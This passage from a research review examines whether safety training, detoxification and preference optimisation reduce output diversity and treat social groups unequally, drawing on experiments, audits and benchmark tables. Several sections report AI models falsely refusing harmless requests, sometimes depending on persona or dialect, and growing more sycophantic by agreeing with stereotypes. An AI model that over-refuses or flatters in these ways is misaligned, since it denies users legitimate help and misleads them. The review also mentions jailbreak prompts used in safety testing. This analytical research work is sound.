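Karouzos and colleagues suspect that using only two source models narrowed the Think line's outputs, but they did not vary the number of sources. In a related explanation, *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes part of the loss of diversity to small, curated datasets, from which a model learns the dominant patterns while neglecting rarer ones.

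In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) directly tested the effect of the number of sources. They had AI models write new answers to about 15,000 questions that already had human-written answers. In one version, a single Llama model answered every question, and in another, four models of similar size shared the questions. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1 chat models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version and on the original human answers.

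Schaffelder and Gatt's main measure was perplexity, which is low when text is predictable to a model. They calculated the perplexity of each fine-tuned model's answers under the original Llama. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on one source, 1.38 after training on four, and 2.68 after training on human answers. Training on several sources therefore kept the output from moving closer to what Llama already tended to write, though training on human answers had a much larger effect. Perplexity is an indirect measure of variety, since a model that gave the same unusual answer every time would also score high. Schaffelder and Gatt found that training on several sources preserved more variety of wording but had less effect on variety of meaning, which matters more in fiction.

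Schaffelder and Gatt also tested safety by putting harmful questions to the models inside known jailbreak prompts. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and for quality, and they counted an answer as dangerous if it scored at least 4 on both. About 39% of the smaller models' answers were dangerous. The version trained on one source produced 36% of these, compared with the 25% it would have produced if the four versions had equal shares. For the 70-billion-parameter model, however, training on several sources led to more dangerous answers as the source models got larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models may refuse in conflicting ways, which could make a model that learns from all of them less likely to refuse.

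So a change in the data that helped diversity coincided with better safety in one case and worse safety in another. This would be surprising if greater diversity always meant less safety. But the experiment tested ordinary fine-tuning that weakens a chat model's existing safeguards, so it provides little evidence about how adding those safeguards affects diversity. Schaffelder and Gatt also acknowledge that the four source models differed in style and in how they refuse, so the number of sources may not have caused the difference.

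### Preference optimisation with safety data

Janiak and colleagues address the central question more directly because they trained with safety data and measured both outcomes. They started with a LLaMA model that had received supervised fine-tuning on general instructions only. They then trained it further on the mixture of general and safety preferences, using four methods: RLHF, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and ORPO combines preferences with continued supervised fine-tuning.

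The table gives their results at temperature 1 on prompts from outside the training sets. Harmful compliance was measured on one set of harmful prompts, and the two diversity scores on a set of harmless ones. The combined score averages measures of wording, meaning and entailment.

| Training | Harmful compliance | Combined diversity | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 58% | 0.536 | 0.288 |
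| DPO | 11% | 0.522 | 0.261 |
| RLHF | 18% | 0.536 | 0.302 |
| KTO | 29% | 0.500 | 0.195 |
| ORPO | 42% | 0.559 | 0.308 |

In experiments by Janiak and colleagues, harmful compliance fell sharply, especially with DPO and RLHF, while the combined diversity score hardly changed. They report that embedding diversity fell with every method except ORPO. Across their four sets of harmless prompts, it fell by 2% to 11% with DPO and by 4% to 32% with KTO. Their detailed figures don't support the claim for RLHF, which scored slightly higher than the supervised model on two of the four sets.

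DPO produced the safest model with only a modest loss of diversity, while KTO produced a less safe model with the largest loss. RLHF cut harmful compliance by more than two thirds with no measurable loss on these prompts. This pattern suggests that the gain in safety doesn't itself cause the loss of diversity, though with only four methods it could be accidental. Still, the RLHF result shows that a large gain in safety doesn't always require a measurable loss of diversity.

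RLHF may have reduced output diversity so little because Janiak and colleagues kept the model close to its starting point, which protects its variety. They adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence from that starting point below 6, because false refusals rose steeply when they let it go higher. False refusals stayed at about 5% or less in all of the models, so repeated apologies can't have affected the diversity scores much.

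The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the safety data, because it introduced that data together with preference optimisation and trained no version on the general preferences alone. The 9% loss of diversity shown for DPO in the table could come from the safety pairs, the general pairs, or DPO itself, regardless of the data. The comparison also begins after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that accounted for most of the loss in Olmo 3.

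### Whether a higher temperature repairs the loss

Janiak and colleagues conclude that adjusting the temperature can largely offset the effect of alignment on diversity. They base this on how much more varied every model's output became when they raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0. On the harmless prompts in the table, the DPO model's embedding diversity rose from 0.090 to 0.261.

But the supervised model also started at 0.090 and rose to 0.288. Raising the temperature made both models more varied, but it also opened a gap between them that was absent at the low temperature. To close the gap, a developer would have to run the DPO model at a higher temperature than the supervised one. If the trend continued, about 1.15 might be enough, but Janiak and colleagues tested nothing above 1.0.

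At temperature *t*, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results to sum to one. In the earlier example of typicality bias, training squared the shares of three family backgrounds, so sampling at a temperature of 2 would take the square roots and restore the original mix exactly.

Raising the temperature cannot reverse other losses, because it makes the shares of different outputs more equal but never changes their order. If training has raised hopeful endings from 10% of stories to 86%, a higher temperature will lower that share towards 50%, but it will not make bleak endings more common than hopeful ones again.

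Models choose one token at a time, so a sampler can't make two plots more equally likely without also making senseless next words more likely relative to sensible ones. For example, if 20 words would fit at some point in a sentence and share 99% of the probability equally, while 100,000 words that don't fit share the remaining 1% equally, a temperature of 1.5 raises the chance of a word that doesn't fit from 1% to about 44%. Real models spread their leftover probability less evenly, so the damage is usually smaller. Many samplers reduce it further by cutting off the least probable words, but this can also remove good continuations that training has made rare.

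Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) make a general argument about this problem in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. They distinguish precision, the share of a model's output that could plausibly be real text, from recall, the share of real text that the model could plausibly produce. Random nonsense is highly varied but has poor recall, since it covers almost none of what people write. In the simplified case they analyse, recall commonly rises with temperature at first and then falls, eventually below its value at temperature 1. They conclude that developers should train models for recall and then lower the temperature if they want more precision.

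An experiment in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers had to raise the sampling temperature to about 1.9 to make an OLMo model's continuations as varied as those in its training data. At that temperature, more of the output fell outside the range of real continuations, and it was less plausible as measured by a separate language model.

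Drawing more samples doesn't necessarily help either. When d'Aliberti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each problem 512 times, the number of different solutions levelled off far below the number available. They found that a higher temperature can produce more solutions, but sometimes lowers accuracy.

Karouzos and colleagues go further and say that no change made at the time of use can fix the collapse in diversity by itself. They tested this partly by making the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, and they report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their detailed results contradict this for summaries of Reddit posts, where embedding diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Summary quality also fell badly, so much of the regained variety may have been poor writing. Diversity changed little on stories and contested questions.

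On balance, raising the temperature is a partial remedy. A moderate increase can recover good answers that are still fairly probable, which may be enough for a loss as small as the one Janiak and colleagues measured. A higher temperature is unlikely to turn 2.6 effective stories back into 6.9 good ones. Verine and colleagues' argument concerns how well models cover real text and includes no comparison of models before and after safety training, so it doesn't establish exactly how much a higher temperature can recover after that training.

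### An experiment with and without safety data

Janiak and colleagues' set-up would need only a few additions to isolate the effect of safety data. One copy of the supervised model would train on both the general and the safety examples, as theirs did. A second would train on the same general examples plus further general ones in place of the safety examples, equal in number, so that both copies received the same amount of training. A third would train on only the original general examples, to show how much the amount of data matters.

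The researchers would ask all three models, and the supervised model they started from, for stories about harmless subjects and for views on contested questions. Before computing diversity, they would set refusals aside and have people discard unusable answers. They would also measure harmful compliance, because finding that safety data left diversity intact would mean little if the data had not made the model safer. Since a model that moves further from its starting point tends to lose more variety, they should compare the three models at equal KL divergence from that starting point as well as at the end of training. They would need several runs of each model, because differences as small as the 0.027 between DPO and the supervised model could easily arise by chance.

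If the copy trained with safety data produced less varied stories than the copy trained with extra general data, the safety data would be responsible. If both lost the same amount of variety compared with the supervised model, the cause would be preference optimisation in general. The copy trained with safety data might even produce the more varied stories. Janiak and colleagues saw something similar with length. An earlier RLHF model trained on general preferences strongly tended to write long answers, but their model, which was also trained on safety data, did not.

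Researchers also need to run the same comparison on supervised fine-tuning, where Olmo 3 lost most of its diversity and where developers often add example refusals. They could vary who writes the refusals. If ten thousand refusals in a single voice made a model's harmless stories more alike, but the same number from many writers did not, the loss would come from how developers collect safety data, and they could avoid it without making the model less safe.

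## Training experiments that measure effects on social groups

A few training experiments have measured effects on social groups directly, which diversity scores cannot do. The oldest date from 2021, before chat models that refuse requests were common. Researchers then mostly wanted to detoxify language models, meaning to stop them from producing insults, slurs and threats. These early experiments isolate the effect of a safety measure better than most later work, because the researchers changed the models only to detoxify them and didn't also teach them to chat or follow instructions.

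### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. All four relied on the same set of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or nontoxic:

- **Fine-tuning (DAPT).** The model trains further on nontoxic comments only, so that it forgets toxic language.
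- **Steering (PPLM).** A classifier estimates toxicity from the model's internal state, and the method adjusts that state at each step to lower the estimate.
- **A second model (GeDi).** A smaller model trained on the comments shifts the probabilities of the next word.
- **Filtering.** The model writes ten continuations, and a classifier picks the least toxic.

Only the first is training in the strict sense, since the others leave GPT-2's own parameters alone.

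Xu and colleagues then measured perplexity (lower for more predictable text) on three sets of harmless tweets. The first set was in African American English, and the second contained equivalents of those tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. The third consisted of 1,000 tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". A model with high perplexity on a dialect will rarely write it and probably understands it poorly, so the test is relevant both to which groups appear in the output and to how well the model serves them.

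Perplexity rose on all three sets, but much more on African American English and on tweets that mention minorities. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mention minorities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the White-Aligned tweets. With the strongest GeDi setting in the comparison, it was almost 400 times as high.

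The figure of 400 exaggerates the practical damage. Perplexity depends on the product of the word probabilities in a text, so a few words that a method makes nearly impossible can dominate it. In a tweet of 20 tokens, cutting the probability of one token by a factor of 10²⁰ multiplies the perplexity by ten. GeDi's default setting is so strong that it made perplexity nearly infinite, and Xu and colleagues used a setting a hundred times weaker for their main comparison.

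They also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified text was less toxic but usually worse, and quality fell more for African American English in staying on topic, fluency and style. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often when the prompt was in that dialect. A hundred prompts is a small sample, but the result agrees with the perplexity scores and doesn't share their weakness.

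Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. And because many toxic comments attack minorities, words for those minorities appear disproportionately in toxic text. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and that 20 comments mention Muslims, of which ten are toxic attacks. Half of the comments that mention Muslims are then toxic, compared with about 9% of the rest. A classifier that learned this association would be more likely to label a harmless story about a Muslim family as toxic.

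Biased labels are a plausible explanation, consistent with four quite different methods all having the same fault. This isn't proven, because all four used the same labels and Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with corrected ones. They acknowledge that some of the loss also comes from training on comments and testing on tweets. That mismatch could itself be worse for a dialect that is rare in the comments. If biased labels are the main cause, the harm to minorities is a side effect that better labels would reduce.

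### Filtering the text a model learns from

Developers can also remove toxic text before training a model. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, after discarding pages that Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the pages. Filtering changes the base model, so it can disadvantage a group before post-training begins.

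The filter did make the models less toxic. The unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 87% of toxic prompts, compared with 41% for the model with the strictest data filter. An output filter, which drew up to four samples and stopped when a second classifier accepted one, lowered the figure to 31%, and both filters together lowered it to 8%.

Welbl and colleagues measured the effect on groups using the loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412). Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for women. The unfiltered model had a lower loss on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), yet filtering raised the loss most for text about Hispanic Americans. Filtering therefore created new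 gaps between groups, and it also widened existing ones, such as the gap between African American English and White-Aligned English. Before filtering, the loss was 5.53 for African American English and 4.77 for White-Aligned English, a difference that makes perplexity about 2.1 times as high for African American English.

Some of this gap may come from training on less text. The model trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted web text no better than a model about a third its size trained on unfiltered text, and a smaller collection could hurt predictions of rare kinds of text most, whatever the filter removed. Welbl and colleagues saw no sign that the models had overfitted to the smaller collections. However, their main comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random 22% of the pages, which would have shown how much of the gap came from the choice of pages.

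**What a small gap can hide.** Loss can also understate harm to a group. Suppose a filter checks each finished text and accepts every kind of text with probability at least ε. Welbl and colleagues prove that for a text of *n* tokens,

$$\text{increase in loss per token} \le -\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}.$$

If 10% of a model's stories were about immigrant families, and an output filter accepted only one in a hundred of these but all the others, their share would fall from 10% to about 0.1%. Counting the stories about immigrant families would reveal this drop, but if the stories were 100 tokens long, the loss on them would rise by less than 0.05 per token. That is smaller than the gap of 0.09 to 0.13 that Welbl and colleagues measured for their own output filter on every group. They conclude that large gaps in loss are good evidence of bias, but that small gaps are poor evidence of fairness.

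**Errors in the toxicity score.** After strong detoxification, human annotators judged most continuations with high toxicity scores to be harmless. Of the continuations that Perspective API still scored as probably toxic after the strictest data filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering the score would increasingly delete harmless text about gay people.

The classifier was also largely responsible for the apparent need for more safety work on African American English. After filtering, it flagged at least one continuation for 22% of prompts in that dialect and 14% of those in White-Aligned English. Human raters scored 100 samples in each condition and found average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

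Welbl and colleagues write that the conflict between low toxicity and good coverage of minorities is "not necessarily unavoidable", particularly if classifiers become less biased. The earlier odds formula for imperfect filters supports this claim, since equal error rates across groups leave a group's share unchanged, but it doesn't show how far those rates can be equalised in practice.

### Preference training on helpfulness and harmlessness

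Detoxification of this kind is simpler than the training that chat models now receive. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, put four base models through the more usual sequence. The models were three sizes of Pythia, an openly published family, and a LLaMA model, with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The training data were about 100,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then applied either reinforcement learning with a reward model or DPO. The table gives the change from the base models, averaged over all four and over both methods:

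| Measure | Test | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype bias | How often the model agrees with statements such as that a given group are drug addicts | 150% higher (worse) | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence | Negligible | A slight rise in fine-tuning, then a fall |
| Machine ethics | How often the model fails to call a wrong act wrong | 31% lower (better) | Both stages |
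| Truthfulness | Accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions | 25% lower (worse) | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Privacy | How often the model reveals details it was told to keep secret | 12% more leaks (worse) | Preference optimisation |

Li and colleagues combined 24 demographic groups with 16 stereotypes, worded each combination in three ways, and asked the models whether they agreed. After training, the share of agreement rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8. They suggest sycophancy as the reason, since people who compare answers for helpfulness may reward a model for agreeing with the user.

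This explanation could also affect how the rest of the table should be read. The ethics test asked models whether each of 983 acts was against human morality. All the acts were wrong, so the correct answer was always yes, while in the stereotype test yes was always the biased answer. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would therefore look both more ethical and more prejudiced, even if its judgments about morality and social groups had not changed. The reason makes little difference to a user who types a prejudiced remark and gets agreement, but adding harmless acts to the first test and statements that contradict stereotypes to the second would show how much of each change is real.

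The toxicity result seems to come from the training data. A readiness to say yes can't explain it, because that test involved no questions. Perspective API scored about 5.7% of the preferred answers in the dataset as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers thus taught the models some toxic language, and the later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers roughly undid this.

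Li and colleagues trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together, so the increase in stereotyping is not clear evidence that safety training causes it. They suspect the helpfulness data. They also used influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving an example more weight, to estimate how much individual training examples contributed to each change. Adding up those estimates separately for the helpfulness and harmlessness examples would be an easy first check on their suspicion, though training on each part alone would be a better test.

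The stereotype test also covers only one aspect of representation: what a model will say about a group when a user mentions that group. A model could reject all 1,152 statements and still give every family in its stories the same background.

### Feedback from different groups of raters

All of these experiments used existing labels, but Ali and colleagues collected their own so they could vary whose judgments a model learned from. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender. The answers came from a model without safety restrictions, which was sometimes given instructions, such as to answer as a believer in patriarchy.

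People disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues had at least two ratings for every answer, and in 85.3% of cases the raters didn't all choose the same point on the five-point scale. Some of the disagreement followed demographic lines:

- Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and 21% lower odds for stereotypical bias.
- Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness.
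- Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals on the same quality.

Differences in odds sound larger than the differences in opinion they describe. If 50% of a group of women called an answer toxic, the first figure implies that about 45% of comparable men would.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven "uncensored" models, which had been modified to refuse little or nothing, on the ratings of one group at a time. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored their answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. The share of answers rated emotionally aware was 4.9 percentage points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher for models trained on White raters' ratings than for those trained on Black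 raters'. Each group supplied the same number of ratings, so the amount of data doesn't explain these differences.

Black and conservative raters had found more of the original answers emotionally aware than other groups did, so they may have a different standard for emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, may apply the other groups' standard. Two experts checked it on 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whose standard it applies. The results therefore don't establish that feedback from Black or conservative raters makes a model less considerate. A fairer test would have each group rate the model trained on its own feedback, which would also directly measure how well the model serves that group.

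Ali and colleagues also tested these models on the quality they hadn't been trained for and found no significant differences between groups. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings, for instance, were about as emotionally aware as models trained on men's. The researchers take this to mean that a model can be trained on a group's preferences without side effects on unrelated behaviour.

That goes too far, because each comparison was between two trained models. If training on toxicity had changed emotional awareness by the same amount in both, the difference between them would be zero. Another of their experiments suggests that something like this happened. It compared models trained on everyone's ratings with the same models before training:

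| Feedback used in DPO | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| Emotional awareness only | about −0.146 | +0.083 |
| Both together | −0.159 | +0.084 |

The second toxicity figure follows from the differences that Ali and colleagues report. Training on toxicity alone produced most of the gain in emotional awareness, and training on emotional awareness alone produced more than half of the reduction in toxicity. These results give some support to Dhingra's claim that training for one objective changes behaviour on others, although here the side effects were beneficial.

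Joint training on toxicity and emotional awareness ratings reduced toxicity by about a third less than training on toxicity ratings alone, and the differences in emotional awareness were too small to be reliable. The two sets of ratings sometimes conflict, since raters also called 20.8% of the emotionally aware answers toxic. But the model trained on toxicity alone was much less toxic than the jointly trained one and about as emotionally aware, so reducing toxicity didn't require giving up emotional awareness, and pooling the data was a poor way to pursue both. The choice of algorithm mattered even more. Joint training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a prompt relative to each other, reduced toxicity by only 0.020.

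### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

The most widely relevant part of the study concerns what to do when raters disagree. Ali and colleagues trained on the toxicity ratings in five versions. They don't give the exact size of each training set, but the number of labels behind it follows from the design:

| Treatment of disagreement | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
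| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agree | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring full consensus did. Ali and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of including minority views, which carry information about safety but are suppressed by voting and consensus.

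Much of the benefit of keeping every rating may instead come from having more labels. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as voting, and requiring consensus discards about 85% of the answers. Using only one rater's rating in effect cuts the full dataset to a third, and it lost about 40% of the benefit.

The number of labels can't fully explain the difference, however, because averaging also left one label per answer and did nearly as well as keeping every rating. An average uses every rater's judgment. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5 for toxicity, the majority rating is 1, while the average rounds to 2, so the third person has some influence. But averaging also reduces random error, so it would improve the labels even if all the raters held the same opinion and some were careless. Majority voting is worse at reducing this error with so few raters. Three people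 using a five-point scale will often pick three different ratings, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, which may be why voting did hardly better than using one rater.

The experiment therefore gives developers a good reason to use all of their ratings, but it does not show that minority opinions in particular made the models safer. Researchers could test this by comparing two training sets of equal size and equal rater agreement, one with raters from many groups and the other with raters from a single group.

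Ali and colleagues did not measure which groups appear in their models' output, although their experiment was well suited to it. The models began with few restrictions and received feedback only on toxicity, so any change could mostly be attributed to safety training rather than to other goals of post-training. The researchers could have tested Dhingra's claim about demographic diversity directly by asking each model for a hundred stories at an ordinary temperature, before and after training, and counting the backgrounds of the families in them.

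### Training a model to match people's answers

The reverse experiment is to train a model for representation and check whether anything else gets worse. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 chat model to give each answer as often as people do. The comparison did not involve safety training.

One version was fine-tuned on American opinion surveys with a few fixed options per question. Jo measured how far the model's answers were from the public's with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how much probability would have to move along the scale of options, and how far, for the two to match. Fine-tuning cut the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions not used in training. Choosing the best single temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17, because temperature can't change which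 options are more probable than others. Training on one topic, such as politics, also brought the model's answers closer to the public's on almost every other topic, such as trust in institutions.

The second version was trained on questions from the quiz show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people answered a question. When asked to name something people read besides books, for example, 49 people said magazines and 43 said newspapers. This task was harder because the model had to come up with the answers itself. On new questions, the total variation distance between the model's answers and people's fell by 0.07 to 0.67, and the share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched anyone's fell from about 30% to 20%.

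Jo then gave both versions eight everyday requests, 100 times each, and read the results. The survey version answered much as before. The quiz version had lost some of its creative ability. It left about a third of its short stories unfinished and wrote more often than before about a girl in a village. Its jokes usually stopped before the punchline.

The jokes were more varied after this training, though. Before it, the model mainly told one joke, in which a man asks a librarian for books on Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat. Afterwards, it asked why the scarecrow won an award, what a tired can opener says and why the bicycle couldn't stand up, but never gave the answers. These incomplete jokes would probably still score higher on an embedding-based measure of diversity.

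The format of the quiz answers seems a likelier cause of the harm to the stories than training to match human answers, because the survey version was also trained to match human answers and showed no such effect. Quiz answers are a few words long and end with a marker that tells the model to stop. Jo observed that the quiz version's answers became shorter on average, and suggests that it had learned to produce this marker early. The evidence comes from one small model and one person's reading, but the same mechanism could matter for safety training. If most of the example answers in a safety dataset are one-sentence refusals, a model might learn to be brief as well as to refuse, and its stories could suffer for a reason unrelated to harmful content. Developers could guard against this by including long, harmless answers in the same training.

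## Audits of filters, reward models and refusals across social groups

An audit checks whether a finished filter, reward model or chat model treats social groups differently. The auditor keeps the content of a text the same, changes only the group, dialect or language, and compares the results. For example, they could write the same request for a story about a family in a rough neighbourhood in standard English and in African American English, then count how often the model refuses each version.

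Because the requests come in pairs, only the pairs with different results are evidence of unequal treatment. Suppose a model receives 100 pairs and refuses only the dialect version in eight of them and only the standard version in two. The refusal rates differ by six percentage points, but a model that treated both versions alike would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. If the split were 80 to 20 in 1,000 pairs, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

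Audits can reveal three kinds of harm. A model may refuse too many harmless requests from one group of users. It may protect a group too little, for instance by writing abuse about disabled people that it would refuse to write about others. Or a group may be missing from the output entirely. These harms affect different people and can have different causes, so finding one is not evidence of the others.

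An audit that finds unequal treatment doesn't show that safety training caused it. A model may serve speakers of a dialect badly because its original training text contained little of that dialect. To attribute the inequality to safety training, an auditor must compare the model with a version that didn't have this training and find that the inequality is smaller in that version. Most audits don't make this comparison.

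### Filters on training data

A simple way to filter a base model's training text is to remove every document that contains any word on a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines the blocklist used for C4, a large public collection of web text. The list originally kept offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "porn", "sex", a slur for gay men and a variant of a racial slur.

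A blocklist removes pages that contain a listed word, regardless of how they use it. C4's blocklist would remove advice about safe sex along with pornography, and a conversation in which gay men use a reclaimed slur along with abuse aimed at them. The C4 audit therefore sorted the removed documents by topic and tested whether the filter disproportionately removed those that mention minorities or are probably in non-white dialects of English. Proportions matter more here than totals because a group's share of the text falls only if the filter removes its documents at a higher rate than the rest. Unequal removal can also affect the trained model. Welbl and colleagues found that toxicity filtering raised their models' loss more for some groups than for others.

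Filters unrelated to safety can also make training data less varied. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) audited a widely used filter for selecting well-written text and found evidence that filtering large web sources makes the data more homogeneous. It argues that this happens because every definition of quality includes a view about whose language is good, and this filter's definition favours text by "a narrow, powerful sector of society". Dropping all safety training would still leave a base model trained on the filtered text. If the model's stories then featured few poor families, or gave them all the same polished voice, the quality filter could be part of the cause.

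### Raters who disagree about what is unsafe

After filtering, raters decide which answers are unsafe, and the resulting labels depend on who the raters are. Suppose 60% of women and 20% of men would call an answer unsafe. If half of the raters are women, 40% of all raters call it unsafe, and a majority vote labels it safe. If 80% of the raters are women, the figure rises to 52%, and a majority vote labels it unsafe.

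*DICES Dataset* (2023) provides data for studying how social groups differ in judging safety. It contains 1,340 conversations with chatbots and more than 2.5 million safety ratings, or about 1,900 per conversation. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the raters were demographically balanced and judged five aspects of safety: harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy. With so many ratings, researchers can estimate how a whole group judges a conversation, which is impossible with the usual two or three raters.

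The dataset's creators say that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere differences of belief from careless rating, badly designed questions and poor material. They also consider 1,340 conversations few. The ratings can therefore show fairly precisely how groups judged these conversations, but the same differences are less certain to appear on other topics.

*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) cites the DICES work as evidence that judgments of harm differ by gender and age. Its benchmark, Demo-SafetyBench, starts from DICES prompts but replaces the human raters with three language models. Each model received a prompt with a demographic profile, such as a young Asian woman at college in a city, and scored the prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). GPT-4o's average score was 0.36 for profiles aged 18 to 25 and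 0.46 for those over 40. Averaged over the three models, the score for every group listed in the paper was within 0.06 of the overall mean.

These scores measure how language models respond to a description of a person, not how people who fit that description judge safety. Comparing the models' scores with the human ratings in DICES would have tested the question in the paper's title more directly. The benchmark also pairs each prompt with a single profile, so the averages for younger and older profiles may come from different prompts. One of the main results, a demographic sensitivity of 0.119 for GPT-4o, is hard to reconcile with the group averages. Naseem and colleagues define demographic sensitivity as the average squared distance between a group's mean and the overall mean, so a value of 0.119 would require typical distances of about 0.35, several times larger than any they list.

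### Reward models and dialect

Reward models learn from such raters. Mire and colleagues measured how well 17 reward models predicted people's preferences in two dialects. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a program to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language. A reward model was correct if it gave the better answer the higher score.

All 17 models were less accurate on the translated text. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. The models averaged about 78% accuracy on the original text, so a 4-point drop means nearly a fifth more mistakes.

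The reward models made some mistakes in dialect that were too strict and others that were too lenient. When someone asked in standard English where to have a sick dog put down, one model rightly scored a sympathetic answer that suggested a vet above a flat refusal. When the same exchange was in dialect, it scored the refusal higher. For a question about interpreting blood test results, another model gave the higher score to advice to see a doctor in standard English, but to an offer to read the results in dialect. A model that had only become stricter with speakers of the dialect would mostly make the first kind of mistake. The presence of both kinds suggests that the models interpret the dialect less reliably, which is consistent with Mire and colleagues' suspicion that preference data contain too little of it.

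All 17 reward models also scored answers higher in mainstream English than when translated into dialect, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations, even when the user's prompt was in dialect. Because preference optimisation changes the odds of an answer exponentially with its score, a language model trained on these scores could stop writing in the dialect almost entirely, even if every rater had judged only helpfulness.

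It is uncertain how large this penalty is for real dialect. The translation program changes spelling as well as grammar, for example turning "upload" into "uploat", and a reward model that penalizes typing errors would also penalize these spellings. In an earlier test of the method on social media texts, speakers of the dialect rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. On text that people had written or spoken, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no clear difference. But that text was mostly tweets, which the models had to score without a prompt, so this test is also a poor match for a conversation.

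It is also unclear how often users would want an answer in dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language trusted a chatbot less when it used that dialect than when it used standard English. The loss of accuracy is more clearly harmful, because people who write in dialect still want the better answer, whatever its style.

### Refusals that depend on a persona

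Audits of chat models measure refusals directly. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) examines Llama 2, a model trained heavily for safety. It concludes that superficial fixes for harmful portrayals of groups can worsen service for some of them, because the balance between helpfulness and safety varies by group. It gives the hypothetical example of a financial chatbot that refuses to deal with a client named Mohammed.

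Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured false refusals in 16 openly available chat models. They asked the models how one of 15 personas, such as a Muslim person or a transgender woman, would classify a text, and varied the wording of the question in nine ways. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive it is. Average refusal rates were 1.4%, 5.6% and 14.7%. The averages conceal large differences between models, as these rates for the task on offensive text show:

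| Family | Earlier model | False refusals | Later model | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama2-13B | 87.4% | Llama3.2-3B | 0.1% |
| Qwen | Qwen1.5-32B | 17.3% | Qwen2.5-32B | 0% |
| Gemma | Gemma-7B | 0.2% | Gemma2-9B | 13.2% |

The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which tested fewer models and tasks, probably overestimated the effect of personas. False refusals nearly disappeared from Llama and Qwen, which suggests that Llama 2's high rate was a side effect of how its developers trained it. Confirming this would also require evidence that the later models refuse as many harmful requests, which the study didn't measure.

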